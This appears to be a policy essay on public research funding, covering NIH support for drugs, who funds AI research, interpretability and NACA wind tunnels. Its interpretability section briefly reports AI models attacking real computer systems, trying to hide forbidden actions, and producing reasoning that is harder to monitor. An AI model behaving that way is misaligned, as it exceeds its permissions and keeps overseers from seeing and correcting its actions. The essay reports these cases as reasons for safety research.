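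The timing of the research is better evidence that the links reflect companies' use of it. When companies developed the first drug of its kind by screening molecules against a known target, publicly funded research on the target came before research on the drug. Companies find other drugs by testing molecules on cells or animals until one has the desired effect, often without knowing why it works. For those drugs, research on the drug came before research on the target. This pattern is what one would expect if companies use target research when their method depends on it.

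Target research also takes a long time to become useful. In earlier work on more than 400 drugs, members of the same team found that approval came, on average, 14 years after research on the drug's target had matured.

### How $1.8 billion becomes $711 million

In 2023, Galkina Cleary and colleagues extended the method to 356 drugs approved from 2010 to 2019. They found NIH-funded research behind all but two. They then estimated what the NIH had spent per drug, using the same accounting economists use for drug companies.

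That accounting includes the cost of failed candidates. It also adds a yearly charge, called a discount rate or cost of capital, on money spent long before a drug goes on sale, because that money could have earned a return elsewhere. The choice of rate matters a lot over delays this long, since a dollar spent twenty years before approval counts as $1.81 at 3% a year and $7.37 at 10.5%.

At a 3% discount rate, the NIH spent an average of $1,630.9 million on basic research on a new target before the first drug for that target won approval. It spent another $58.5 million on applied research on the drug and $80.6 million on trials of candidates that failed, for a total of $1,770 million.

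But research on a target can help with every later drug that uses the same target. An existing catalogue listed 1,467 comparable drugs and 515 targets, or 2.85 drugs per target. Dividing the target research among them gives:

$1,630.9 million ÷ 2.85 = $572.2 million

Adding the other two costs, which belong to a single drug, gives the NIH's cost per drug:

$572.2 million + $58.5 million + $80.6 million = $711.3 million

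The table shows how much the result depends on these choices. The higher of the two company estimates uses data from ten large drug companies, and the lower one uses audited accounts from a sample that may include too many small firms.

| Cost per approved drug, in millions of dollars | No yearly charge | 3% | 7% | 10.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, all target research charged to the first drug | 1,472 | 1,770 | 2,305 | 3,031 |
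| NIH, target research shared by 2.85 drugs | 599 | 711 | 911 | 1,179 |
| Companies, higher estimate | 1,500 | – | – | 2,800 |
| Companies, lower estimate | 374, without failures | – | – | 1,600 |

Galkina Cleary and colleagues' main conclusion, that the NIH invested no less than industry, depends on counting all the target research as a cost of the first drug. That is reasonable for estimating how much research had to exist before a new kind of drug could appear, but it is a poor measure of the public cost of an average drug. When the cost of target research is divided among drugs, the NIH's figure is $711 million, less than half of even the lower company figure of $1,600 million.

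They charge the NIH 3% and companies 10.5% because 3% is roughly what government borrowing has cost, while company investors expect a return. Since taxpayers' money has other uses too, one could argue for charging the NIH 10.5% as well. That would raise its shared cost to $1,179 million, which is still below both company estimates. The 3% rate therefore makes the public contribution look smaller, but the conclusion about industry doesn't depend on it.

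Even a perfect cost comparison would show only how much each party spent. Research that was indispensable to a drug may have cost less than research that contributed little to it.

### Trials, and a count from the other direction

Public money is much scarcer in clinical trials. Zhou and colleagues looked at 387 drugs approved from 2010 to 2019 and found $8.1 billion in NIH funding connected with trials for 240 of them. NIH spending on the three phases came to an estimated $49 million per drug, about 10% of what companies reported spending. That percentage was about 25% in phase 1, a little over 20% in phase 2 and only 4% in phase 3, the most expensive phase.

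For a typical drug, 10% is probably too high. The $49 million is the sum of the averages for each phase, and each average leaves out drugs for which the NIH paid nothing in that phase. Spreading the money for these phases over all 387 drugs gives about $19 million per drug, or roughly 4% of company spending. But when Zhou and colleagues compared NIH and company spending on 60 drugs for which they had both figures, they put the NIH's share at 12%. The NIH total leaves out unpublished trials.

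More than 90% of the NIH's trial money went through research centres and cooperative programmes, such as networks of hospitals that run trials. Very little went through projects proposed by individual scientists. Even for trials, the NIH mostly paid for facilities and staff that many trials could use.

Schulthess and colleagues, a team led by a consultancy, object that studies starting from approved drugs ignore the research that led nowhere. They started instead with 23,230 NIH grants from 2000 and looked for products that resulted. They linked the grants to 8,126 patents, which led to 41 treatments in clinical trials and 18 approved ones. By their count, the NIH had spent $0.67 billion on the 18 approved treatments and private funders had spent $44.3 billion.

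Starting with grants helps avoid looking only at successes. But this count tracks only patents, so it would miss a grant that paid for the discovery of a drug target and produced a paper about it but no patent. Most of the research behind Gleevec was of that kind.

The private total is also an odd measure of research spending because it includes share sales, licence fees and the prices paid for whole companies, but leaves out much of what drug companies spent internally. One cancer drug, Trodelvy, accounts for $22.5 billion, about half of the total.

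Schulthess and colleagues also found that treatments with more private funding were more likely to win approval, while public funding made no statistically significant difference. Companies stop paying for drugs whose trials go badly, so the finding doesn't show that private money causes success.

### What an extra grant produces

To measure the effect of public research funding, economists need research areas that received more money for reasons unrelated to how promising they were. Azoulay and colleagues found such a reason in how the NIH chooses grants.

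Committees of scientists, each covering a field such as cell signalling, score the applications. Separate NIH institutes, most covering a group of diseases such as cancer, then fund applications in order of rank until the money runs out. An application just above the cut-off is hardly better than one just below it, but only the first gets a grant.

Suppose two areas, say cell signalling in cancer and in heart disease, each have ten grant applications close to the cut-off and could expect about five to succeed. If seven succeed in one area and three in the other, the first has received two more grants than expected, by luck. Azoulay and colleagues used these chance differences in funding to compare areas between 1980 and 2012, after allowing for differences between diseases, fields and years.

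Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues found that an extra $10 million of NIH funding in an area led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, or about one patent for every two or three grants. The figure in their 2015 working paper was 2.3, which people still often quote. Half of the additional patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for, so a study limited to that disease would miss them.

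These results answer much of the objection that companies would have done the work anyway. The researchers counted all company patents in related areas, including those that cited no NIH research. If companies had simply dropped projects that universities took over, the total would not have risen. Companies in unlucky areas could also use research paid for by charities and other governments, so the estimate already accounts for any gap those funders filled.

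It applies only to small changes in funding, though. Other funders might easily replace one lost grant but not thousands. A patent also may not lead to a drug. Sampat describes a study by Blume-Kohout of 67 disease categories, in which higher NIH funding was followed by many more drugs entering phase 1 trials but no reliable increase in phase 3. The study couldn't rule out that promising disease areas had attracted both public and private money, but it is a reason not to estimate the number of new medicines directly from the number of patents.

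### A 40% smaller NIH

In 2025 the White House proposed cutting the NIH's budget from about $48 billion to about $27 billion in 2026, according to *How NIH-Funded Science Supports US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025) by ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington. That September, *Science* published a paper by Azoulay, Clancy, Danielle Li and Sampat on what such a cut would have meant in the past. Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* that the team used review scores to identify the lowest-ranked 40% of grants from 1980 to 2007. They called these grants "at risk" and looked for them in the patents of 557 drugs approved from 2000 to 2023.

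*What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (Good Science Project, 2025) measured the drugs' connection to NIH funding in two ways, with very different results. Only 40 of the drugs (7%) had a patent that acknowledged NIH support, and for 14 of those the support came from an at-risk grant. But 331 (59%) had a patent that cited at least one NIH-funded paper, and 286 (51%) had one that cited a paper from an at-risk grant.

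An acknowledgement means that the invention came out of NIH-funded work. That is rare because most NIH grants produce knowledge that nobody can patent as a drug. *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs* (Ledley and Galkina Cleary, 2023) traced $164 billion of NIH research related to 313 drugs. Only 0.38% of the money for basic research and 1.5% of the money for applied research went to projects that produced patents protecting those drugs from competition.

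The people writing a patent need only think a paper worth mentioning to cite it. Sampat reports the same gap starting from grants, with 8% of NIH grants leading directly to a patent and 31% producing a paper that a company's patent later cites.

The share of drugs that "depend on" the NIH therefore ranges from 7% to 100%, depending on what counts as a link:

| Link between a drug and the NIH | Drugs | Share |
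|---|---|---|
| A patent acknowledges NIH support | 40 of 557 | 7% |
| An NIH-funded patent helps protect the drug from competition | 34 of 313 | 11% |
| At least a quarter of a patent's citations are to at-risk research | 65 of 557 | 12% |
| A patent cites at least one paper from an at-risk grant | 286 of 557 | 51% |
| A patent cites at least one NIH-funded paper | 331 of 557 | 59% |
| The NIH put money into clinical trials of the drug | 240 of 387 | 62% |
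| The NIH funded a paper on the drug or its target | 210 of 210 | 100% |

The 7% is clearly too low as a measure of the NIH's influence, because it would leave out Gleevec. The 51% partly reflects how many papers patents cite, so it doesn't mean that half of all new drugs would be missing. If each NIH-funded paper had a 40% chance of coming from an at-risk grant, a drug whose patents cited only four such papers would have an 87% chance of being linked to at least one at-risk grant.

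Azoulay and colleagues accept that a drug might have existed without a paper its patent cites, and they offer the 12% figure as a stricter test. That test still depends on a judgement about how much citation is enough. A drug would fail it if its patent cited one essential paper among fifty minor ones.

Sampat describes research by Li and Agha showing that better grant scores predict more papers, citations and patents, so losing the lowest-ranked 40% of grants should reduce the benefits by less than 40%. But Clancy reports no evidence that the links to at-risk grants involved lower-quality work.

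The *Science* paper also leaves out much that a smaller NIH would have affected. It covers only small-molecule drugs, which chemists can make, and so excludes vaccines, gene therapies and antibodies. It doesn't trace research that contributed to a drug only through later research, or count scientists who would never have been trained. Azoulay told Fierce Biotech that people should take the analysis seriously even if they don't take it literally, which seems about right.

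The Congressional Budget Office's *How Changes to Funding for the NIH* (2025), written at the request of members of Congress, considers a permanent 10% cut to the agency's funding. The office estimated that the resulting loss of research before clinical trials would eventually reduce the number of new drugs by about 4.5%, or two a year, according to Healthcare Economist's *Impact of NIH Funding Cuts on Drug Development* (2025). Star Tribune's *Health cuts would result in fewer drugs for Americans, Budget Office reports* gives the baseline as about 44 new drugs a year.

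The office did not multiply its estimate by four, which would suggest about eight fewer drugs a year from a 40% cut. Congressional Democrats had asked about cuts of 35% to 38%, but the office had not established whether past data could support an estimate for changes that large, according to the Denver Gazette's *Congressional forecaster says Trump health research cuts* (2025).

Congress did not adopt the 40% cut. Clinical Leader (2026) called Congress's response encouraging and judged that funding delays had done harm, though far less than the original plan would have. ITIF reported that the administration had cancelled more than 2,100 NIH grants worth about $9.5 billion by May 2025. Judges later found some of the cancellations illegal.

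The NIH spent its full budget in 2025 but funded fewer grants, because it paid the whole cost of some multi-year projects at the start, as Fierce Biotech's *Despite delays, NIH grants generated a 250% return on $36.6B investment* reports. Azoulay expects research cuts to begin affecting new drugs after about fifteen years. If he is right, the projects that the NIH cancelled or never funded in 2025 could begin to reduce the number of new medicines around 2040.

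## Basic research on frontier AI

Public money paid for much of the early science behind today's AI models, as it did for medicines. The evidence for AI is thinner because it has no equivalent of the FDA's records linking each product to its patents. The nearest substitute is the acknowledgements section of research papers, where scientists name their funders.

### Who paid for the older ideas

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, has the longest public history of the ideas traced here. In 1983 Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson of the University of Massachusetts described a program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, with no feedback except a signal when it failed. They acknowledged funding from the US Air Force. AI companies now use reinforcement learning to improve how models reason. *The Case Against a Single AI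 Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues at Princeton presented in 2009. Three years later, a contest based on it persuaded many researchers that neural networks could beat other methods if they had enough data. The ImageNet paper acknowledges a National Science Foundation grant, but also money from Google, Intel, Microsoft and Yahoo.

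Diffusion models generate pictures by learning to remove noise from an image step by step. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Stanford and Berkeley proposed the method in 2015, with money from the US Navy's research office, the online school Khan Academy and private foundations. In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley made it work much better. The Navy and the National Science Foundation supported them, and Google provided computing time.

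Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017 as a faster way to translate text. It relies on attention, a technique that lets a model weigh how relevant each word in a passage is to the word it is working on. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had introduced attention for translation in 2014 and acknowledged support from several Canadian public funders. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, published FlashAttention, which computes the same attention result faster by moving less data in and out of a chip's slower memory. Their funders included the National Science Foundation, the NIH, the US military and many companies.

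The credit for the transformer is as hard to divide as the credit for Gleevec. Google's researchers needed attention to build it, but attention wasn't enough on its own. Acknowledgements in papers don't show how much each funder gave, or whether the work would have happened without the money. For medicines, Azoulay and colleagues used luck in grant decisions to estimate what public money added. Nobody seems to have done the same for AI, so this history shows that public money supported early work on several important ideas, but not that the ideas depended on it.

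### Who pays for papers, and who gets cited

Public money still supports a large part of published AI research. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, using a publications database that records the funders named in acknowledgements. About half of the papers named only public or non-profit funders, and about a tenth named a company.

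| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Share | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 51% | 44 | 171 |
| Company | 4,801 | 10% | 86 | 304 |
| None | 19,820 | 40% | 10 | 49 |

The 10% figure understates what companies contribute. A researcher employed by Google has little reason to list Google as a funder, so the transformer paper, which names no funder, would count as unfunded. The database also lacked NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. The study calls the company funders "Big Tech", but it put any funder that was neither public nor non-profit in that category.

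The median company-funded paper had about twice as many citations as the median publicly funded one. Gnewuch and Ruas also report a wider gap, with 12% of company-funded papers and 4% of publicly funded ones reaching high citation rates, but this comparison is misleading because they divided each group's h-index by its number of papers. An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each. A bigger group tends to have a higher h-index, so each paper needs more citations to count toward it, and the share of papers that count falls even if the papers are just as good. The medians don't have this problem, but they can't show whether company money improves papers or goes to researchers who were already doing well.

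The study also gives a rough test of whether public AI research differs in kind from company research, as Dyèvre found for patents. The differences are small. Company-funded papers cited work that was 4.79 years old on average, against 4.92 years for publicly funded papers. Company-funded papers sent 77% of their citations to their ten most-cited fields, against 75% for publicly funded papers. Publicly funded papers did lean more towards theory, but the gaps in citation age and field concentration are smaller than one would expect if public funders were mostly paying for slow, general science that companies ignore.

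These figures stop in 2022, just as large models were taking over the field. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers papers at eight conferences from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, meaning large models adaptable to many tasks. Their share of all accepted papers grew from 2% to 35% in two years. In a sample of about 6,500 foundation model papers, including some that one conference had rejected or the authors had withdrawn, 4,851 had a senior author at a university and 1,425 had one at a company. Google and Microsoft each published more than any single university.

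Only 15% of the papers gave details of their funding. Among those that named a type of funder, about 85% had government money and 29% had company money; some had both. University authors probably have more reason to name a grant, so these percentages are weak evidence about how the remaining papers were funded.

The median paper used only four GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, though a few huge projects raised the mean to 46. These numbers are uncertain because few papers report their hardware. Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 lead authors and found that 46% of the papers they could check had used more GPUs than the published version stated. Papers from institutions with more total computing power tended to have more citations, perhaps partly because famous institutions have both more chips and more readers.

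Most of this research studies models that already exist. Only 13% of the papers dealt with pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Nearly half dealt with running finished models. Researchers most often used models from the Llama family, which Meta had released for anyone to download. Much university research on large models now builds on something a company made, whereas in medicines, companies build on publicly funded work on drug targets.

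### Where the ideas inside models come from

Paper counts don't show which papers mattered. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives more direct evidence, with a list of 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. By Barnett's classification, companies produced 29 of them and universities 7.

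The university contributions include FlashAttention, AdamW (a common method for adjusting a model during training), and a widely used way of splitting text into pieces. Universities produced four of the 15 improvements from before 2022 and three of the 21 since then. Their share fell, as one would expect, but the numbers are small.

The list understates universities' role in some ways. It gives each improvement a single label, which hides joint work. One "industry" entry, a method for running models with less memory, had a doctoral student at the University of Washington as its first author. Developers also tend to cite their own colleagues, and DeepSeek produced five of the 17 improvements that Barnett found in DeepSeek-V3. The list also leaves out the research that each improvement built on. For example, it includes the transformer but not attention, which the transformer built on. A similar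 list for medicines would credit Gleevec to Novartis and leave out the chromosome discovery that led to it.

Even with those corrections, universities can't be the main direct source of recent improvements in pretraining. Most entries on the list are applied research, meant to make training cheaper or more effective. Companies have strong reason to fund such work themselves.

### How much computing a discovery takes

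If discoveries needed thousands of chips, few public researchers could make them. Barnett used the experiments in the original papers to estimate how much computing went into each of the 36 improvements. Google's researchers, for instance, trained all their transformers on one machine with eight chips. Together, those chips had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100, a later chip.

Barnett then asked how many of the improvements researchers could have found under strict limits on computing. About half needed no more than eight H100s, and about half needed no more total computing than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards.

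The two halves overlap only in part. Some methods for spreading training across many chips need only a short test, which takes almost no computing in total but requires hundreds of chips at once. Going by Barnett's table, only about a third of the 36 improvements would meet both limits. The table has no hardware figure for 13 of them, including most of those that used the most computing, so the share that needed only eight H100s is probably below half.

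Computing requirements are also rising. Among improvements that needed significant computing, requirements grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If the trend continues, the median new improvement in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. All these figures leave out failed experiments, which can use far more computing than the successful one.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that testing an idea at scale may matter most. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that better methods had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and asked which methods were responsible.

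They measured each method's gain by how much computing it saves. If the old method needs an amount of computing *C* to reach some level of performance and the new one needs only *C*/*f*, the gain is *f*. First they removed modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time. Most of the gains were less than a factor of two. Multiplying them together suggested a total gain of 21.7 over an older design called an LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time. When they tested all the improvements together, the total was 7.9, far below 22,000.

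The missing part came from improvements whose value grows with scale. Suppose that a model's avoidable error falls with computing as *kC*⁻ᵖ under the old method and *mC*⁻q under the new one. Setting the two errors equal and solving for the computing saved gives a gain proportional to:

*C*^(1 − *p*/*q*)

If *p* equals *q*, the exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method improves faster, so that *q* is larger than *p*, the gain grows with scale. With a hypothetical *p*/*q* of 0.8, a thousandfold increase in computing makes the gain about four times larger.

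The gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that transformers needed about 8 times less computing to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. At the scale of leading models in 2023, they estimate that the switch produced a 352-fold gain. A further 3.7-fold gain came from the "Chinchilla" rule, a 2022 finding by Google's DeepMind that developers should increase a model's size and its training data together. Multiplied together, the two give a gain of about 1,300-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is 88% of the 3,360-fold gain the team could account for.

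Both came from companies. The team's largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the results for 2023 are long extrapolations. Those results account for 3,360 of the original 22,000, and that estimate may be too high.

Together with Barnett's figures, the result suggests that a small team could have invented the transformer on modest equipment, but that at that scale it would have looked like a useful improvement rather than a revolutionary one. Epoch AI, a research institute, similarly separates advances that help at small scale from those that help little, or even hurt performance, until someone uses a great deal of computing power. A university can easily overlook an advance of the second kind, or find it and be unable to prove that it works.

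*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* offers a different account of recent progress. Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of each year's public methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. The comparison starts after the transformer was introduced, so it doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues. Patel and Han also think model research was worth more than their figure suggests, because that research made much larger training runs possible.

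*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the small company Magic, describes a model that matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the computing. The training run cost about $0.5 million, which a large research grant could cover. That figure excludes the experiments that led up to the run, which are usually harder for a university to afford.

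### From paper to product

The delay between research and product, which Nelson gave as one reason companies underinvest in basic research, is much shorter in AI. Half of the improvements dated in Barnett's table were less than about two and a half years old when Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 came out. The true delay is even shorter, because some had already been used in earlier models. One method for choosing training data appeared in May 2024, two months before Meta published its paper on Llama 3.

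Some ideas took much longer. DeepSeek used a technique for organising work on a chip that university researchers had published ten years earlier, and four decades separate the pole-balancing program from today's reasoning models. The delays on the list may be short partly because it consists of improvements to a known design, the transformer. Developers can adopt such improvements quickly once the design exists.

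AI companies also have more reason than most to do basic research, because they can sell one improved model to every industry. The Chinchilla rule, for example, is general knowledge with immediate commercial value. The difference is one of degree, since drug companies do basic research too, as the milestone counts for important drugs showed.

### What companies keep to themselves

A drug patent has to describe the invention publicly, but an AI company can sell access to a model without explaining how it was trained. Barnett studied Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because their developers had published the details, and could not include the private work of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Any count of where AI ideas come from therefore leaves out most of the work at the frontier.

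Companies may also be publishing less of their research at conferences. The share of papers that acknowledge company funding peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas point out that companies increasingly release reports on their own websites instead, without outside review.

In November 2026 OpenAI made an exception and published a record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the decision took some consideration because competitors can see from the figures where OpenAI stands, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the AI researcher and author Sebastian Raschka called the publication rare transparency from a closed laboratory. The figures show how fast OpenAI's models have improved,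 but nobody could use them to reproduce the improvement.

Secrecy makes the exchange between public and private research one-sided. OpenAI can use anything a university publishes, while the university may spend two years rediscovering something OpenAI already knows. Secrecy therefore reduces what public funding adds at the frontier, but it may increase what that funding adds elsewhere, because smaller companies and researchers in other countries can learn from the university's paper but not from OpenAI's private work. Open models such as Llama only partly solve the problem, because a researcher who downloads one can study how it behaves but can't compare it with the versions that failed.

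### How models work

Interpretability looks like the most likely gap in companies' research. It is one of the fields that CSIS thinks companies have too little reason to fund. Engineers can build a model without knowing how it reaches its answers, much as doctors used some drugs for decades before anyone knew why they worked.

Anthropic was for years a leading private funder of this work. Its interpretability team wanted to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026, the company announced different priorities. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that over the previous year the team had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

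The team gives practical reasons. Models have begun to misbehave in ways that need investigating, including attacking real computer systems and trying to hide forbidden actions. Developers often check a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models can solve harder problems without writing their reasoning down. Anthropic found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult, while tools that translate its internal activity into text are improving. Lindsey adds that the team will continue some basic science.

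Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.) describes the team's move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and towards problems where it can measure its progress.

Two of the best-known company teams moved away from the long-term goal within about a year of each other. This fits the theory that companies underfund slow research with widely shared benefits, but it could also mean that the original approach wasn't working well enough. If so, the companies' withdrawal isn't enough reason for a public funder to step in. The funder would also need a different approach to pay for, or some reason to expect better results from the same one.

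Companies also still fund basic research. In November 2026 Goodfire, a firm that sells interpretability tools, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues report that individual neurons, the small computing units inside a model, are easier to describe and predict than researchers had thought.

Public researchers have the advantage of not having to investigate last month's incident at a company, and they can do much of the work on open models with a modest number of chips. But the most worrying behaviour may appear first in models they can't inspect. This would hinder work on a general theory of how neural networks work less than research on one particular model, which is one reason to think that public money is better suited to the field's long-term research.

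### If AI does the research

Some people expect companies to fill these gaps anyway, because AI will make research much faster. Pachocki's figures are the best recent evidence for this view.

The figures measure log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. A model reads a text it hasn't seen before and, at each step, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a short piece of text). Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, but no model can reach that on real text.

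When OpenAI tested its models on its own private code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks an avalanche of basic advances in pretraining, similar to the recent one in mathematics, is conceivable as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

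METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then measured the pace in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) by fitting two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and about eight months at the new one.

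The exact number should be read with caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens, which can shift the score, and that the test used little data. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Pretraining also accounts for only part of a model's capability. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses nearly three years apart, but GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that Pachocki's own post lists this limit, along with the difficulty of comparing companies.

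None of this casts much doubt on the acceleration itself, but the curve cannot show how much of it AI caused. More chips, better data and better ideas from people would also lower the loss. Some other evidence suggests that AI is helping. According to Huxiu, OpenAI said its coding agent contributed to insights about pretraining. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks lasting two to four hours that OpenAI's agents could finish alone rose from 23% to 46%.

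Pretraining is also well suited to automation, because every experiment ends with a score. Patel and Han mention AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's argument that automated researchers could improve training data by trying many versions and keeping the best. The recent results in mathematics had a similar advantage, because a computer can check a proof. Nobody has a comparable score for whether an explanation of a neural network is complete. If AI speeds up measurable research first, the gap between the research companies do quickly and the research they leave undone could grow for a while.

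Cheaper research would change the earlier spillover example, in which a company turned down a $100 million project that would earn it only $60 million. If AI halved the cost to $50 million, the company would do the project without public help. If the project would earn the company only $5 million, the cost would have to fall by more than 95%.

Cheaper research also makes projects worthwhile that were too expensive for anyone before, and some of those will mostly benefit the public. So AI would shift the gap towards research with little private value rather than close it. The chips that run AI researchers are also scarce, so the cost of studying how models work includes what a company could have earned by using those chips for its next product.

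A better argument against public funding now is that a government could save most of the money by waiting, if AI can do in 2029 what would take a university group five years starting today. That works only if nobody needs the answer sooner. But Lindsey describes a team that already needs better ways to see inside its models, and whose current tools are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

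## Shared test facilities, from wind tunnels to public computing

Governments can also build research instruments that cost more than any one company will pay, or that would help a company's competitors as much as itself, and publish the measurements. The best-documented example is American aviation between the world wars, when the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) ran wind tunnels that no aircraft maker could match. Congress founded NACA in 1915, and it became the core of NASA in 1958.

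NACA was cheap. After adjusting for inflation, its first 25 years together cost less than a third of what NASA spent on aeronautics in a single year of the late 1970s, according to the economist David Mowery in *Federal Funding of Research and Development in Transportation*.

### What a wind tunnel measures

A wind tunnel blows air past a stationary aircraft or model mounted on a balance, an instrument that measures the forces on it. The main ones are lift, which holds an aircraft up, and drag, which slows it down. Engineers can change the shape of a wing and measure the effect without building a new aircraft or risking a pilot.

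Small models can give misleading results, because air flows differently around small objects. The number that matters is the Reynolds number, which compares the momentum of the moving air with its viscosity, or stickiness:

Re = *ρVL*/*μ*

Here *ρ* is the density of the air, *V* its speed, *L* the size of the object and *μ* the viscosity. At speeds well below the speed of sound, air flows in the same pattern around two objects of the same shape if their Reynolds numbers are equal.

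Take a wing that measures 2 metres from front to back and flies at 50 metres per second, about 112 miles per hour. Air has a density of about 1.2 and a viscosity of about 0.000018 in metric units, which gives:

1.2 × 50 × 2 ÷ 0.000018 ≈ 6.7 million

A model one-twentieth the size, in the same wind, has a Reynolds number of only about 330,000. To match the full-size Reynolds number by speed alone, the tunnel would have to blow air at 1,000 metres per second, about three times the speed of sound, where air behaves differently.

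Max Munk, a German engineer working for NACA, proposed compressing the air instead. At twenty times normal pressure, air is twenty times as dense but hardly more viscous, so the small model's Reynolds number rises to 6.7 million. NACA's Variable-Density Tunnel, a wind tunnel inside a steel pressure tank, began operating in October 1922. Its air moved more slowly than most aircraft flew, so it matched real flight closely but not exactly, and turbulence inside the tunnel distorted some of the results.

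The tunnel's most useful product was a catalogue of wing sections, the shapes you see when you slice through a wing from front to back. NACA's engineers changed one feature of the shape at a time, and in 1933 they published measurements for 78 related sections. Designers could then look up a section's lift and drag without testing it. Each section's name describes its shape. In NACA 2412, the wing's centre line curves upward by at most 2% of the distance from front to back and peaks 40% of the way back, and the wing's maximum thickness is 12% of that distance. The Cessna 172, a light aircraft that first flew in the 1950s, uses this section.

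Tests of small models in compressed air could not reproduce the gaps, air leaks and hot engine of a real aircraft. In 1931 NACA opened a tunnel 30 feet high and 60 feet wide, which could hold a whole aircraft with its engine running. Engineers would seal and smooth an aircraft, then put its parts back one by one to measure how much drag each caused. In 1938 such tests showed how to raise the top speed of the Brewster Buffalo, a Navy fighter, from 250 to 281 miles per hour without a stronger engine.

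### A question from the manufacturers

The engine cowling is the best example of how NACA's work reached industry. Many aircraft of the 1920s had radial engines, with cylinders that stuck out like the spokes of a wheel so that passing air could cool them. The cylinders caused a lot of drag, but designers expected that covering them would make the engine overheat.

In May 1926 NACA invited manufacturers to its laboratory at Langley Field in Virginia, and 46 people came. According to historian James Hansen's *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling*, an unidentified attendee asked how far a metal cover, or cowling, could extend over an engine's cylinders without spoiling the cooling. Several others said they wanted to know too.

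NACA was just finishing a tunnel where it could answer the question. The tunnel was 20 feet across, then the largest in the world, and could hold a full-size propeller and fuselage. The local power stations could not supply enough electricity for it, so NACA ran it on two surplus Navy submarine engines.

Fred Weick, the engineer in charge, designed ten cowling arrangements, from no cover to a complete one. He sent his plan to the manufacturers and the armed forces, who approved it. His team then adjusted each cowling until the engine stayed about as cool as it did without one, and measured the drag. The complete cover reduced drag 2.6 times as much as the best conventional cowling did.

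NACA published the results in November 1928 and told manufacturers that they could fit the cowling for about $25. The cowling raised the top speed of an Army Curtiss Hawk from 118 to 137 miles per hour. In February 1929 a Lockheed aircraft with the new cowling set a non-stop record from Los Angeles to New York, and Lockheed sent NACA a telegram giving it "all credit".

### How much credit NACA deserves

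The cowling won NACA the Collier Trophy, the most prestigious award in American aviation. Hansen thinks the award was deserved, but that journalists exaggerated the cowling's importance and NACA's publicists claimed too much credit for the industry's use of it. Cruder cowlings already existed in several countries. Manufacturers had to fit the new one to each type of aircraft, and on some aircraft of the period it would have worked much less well than on the Hawk.

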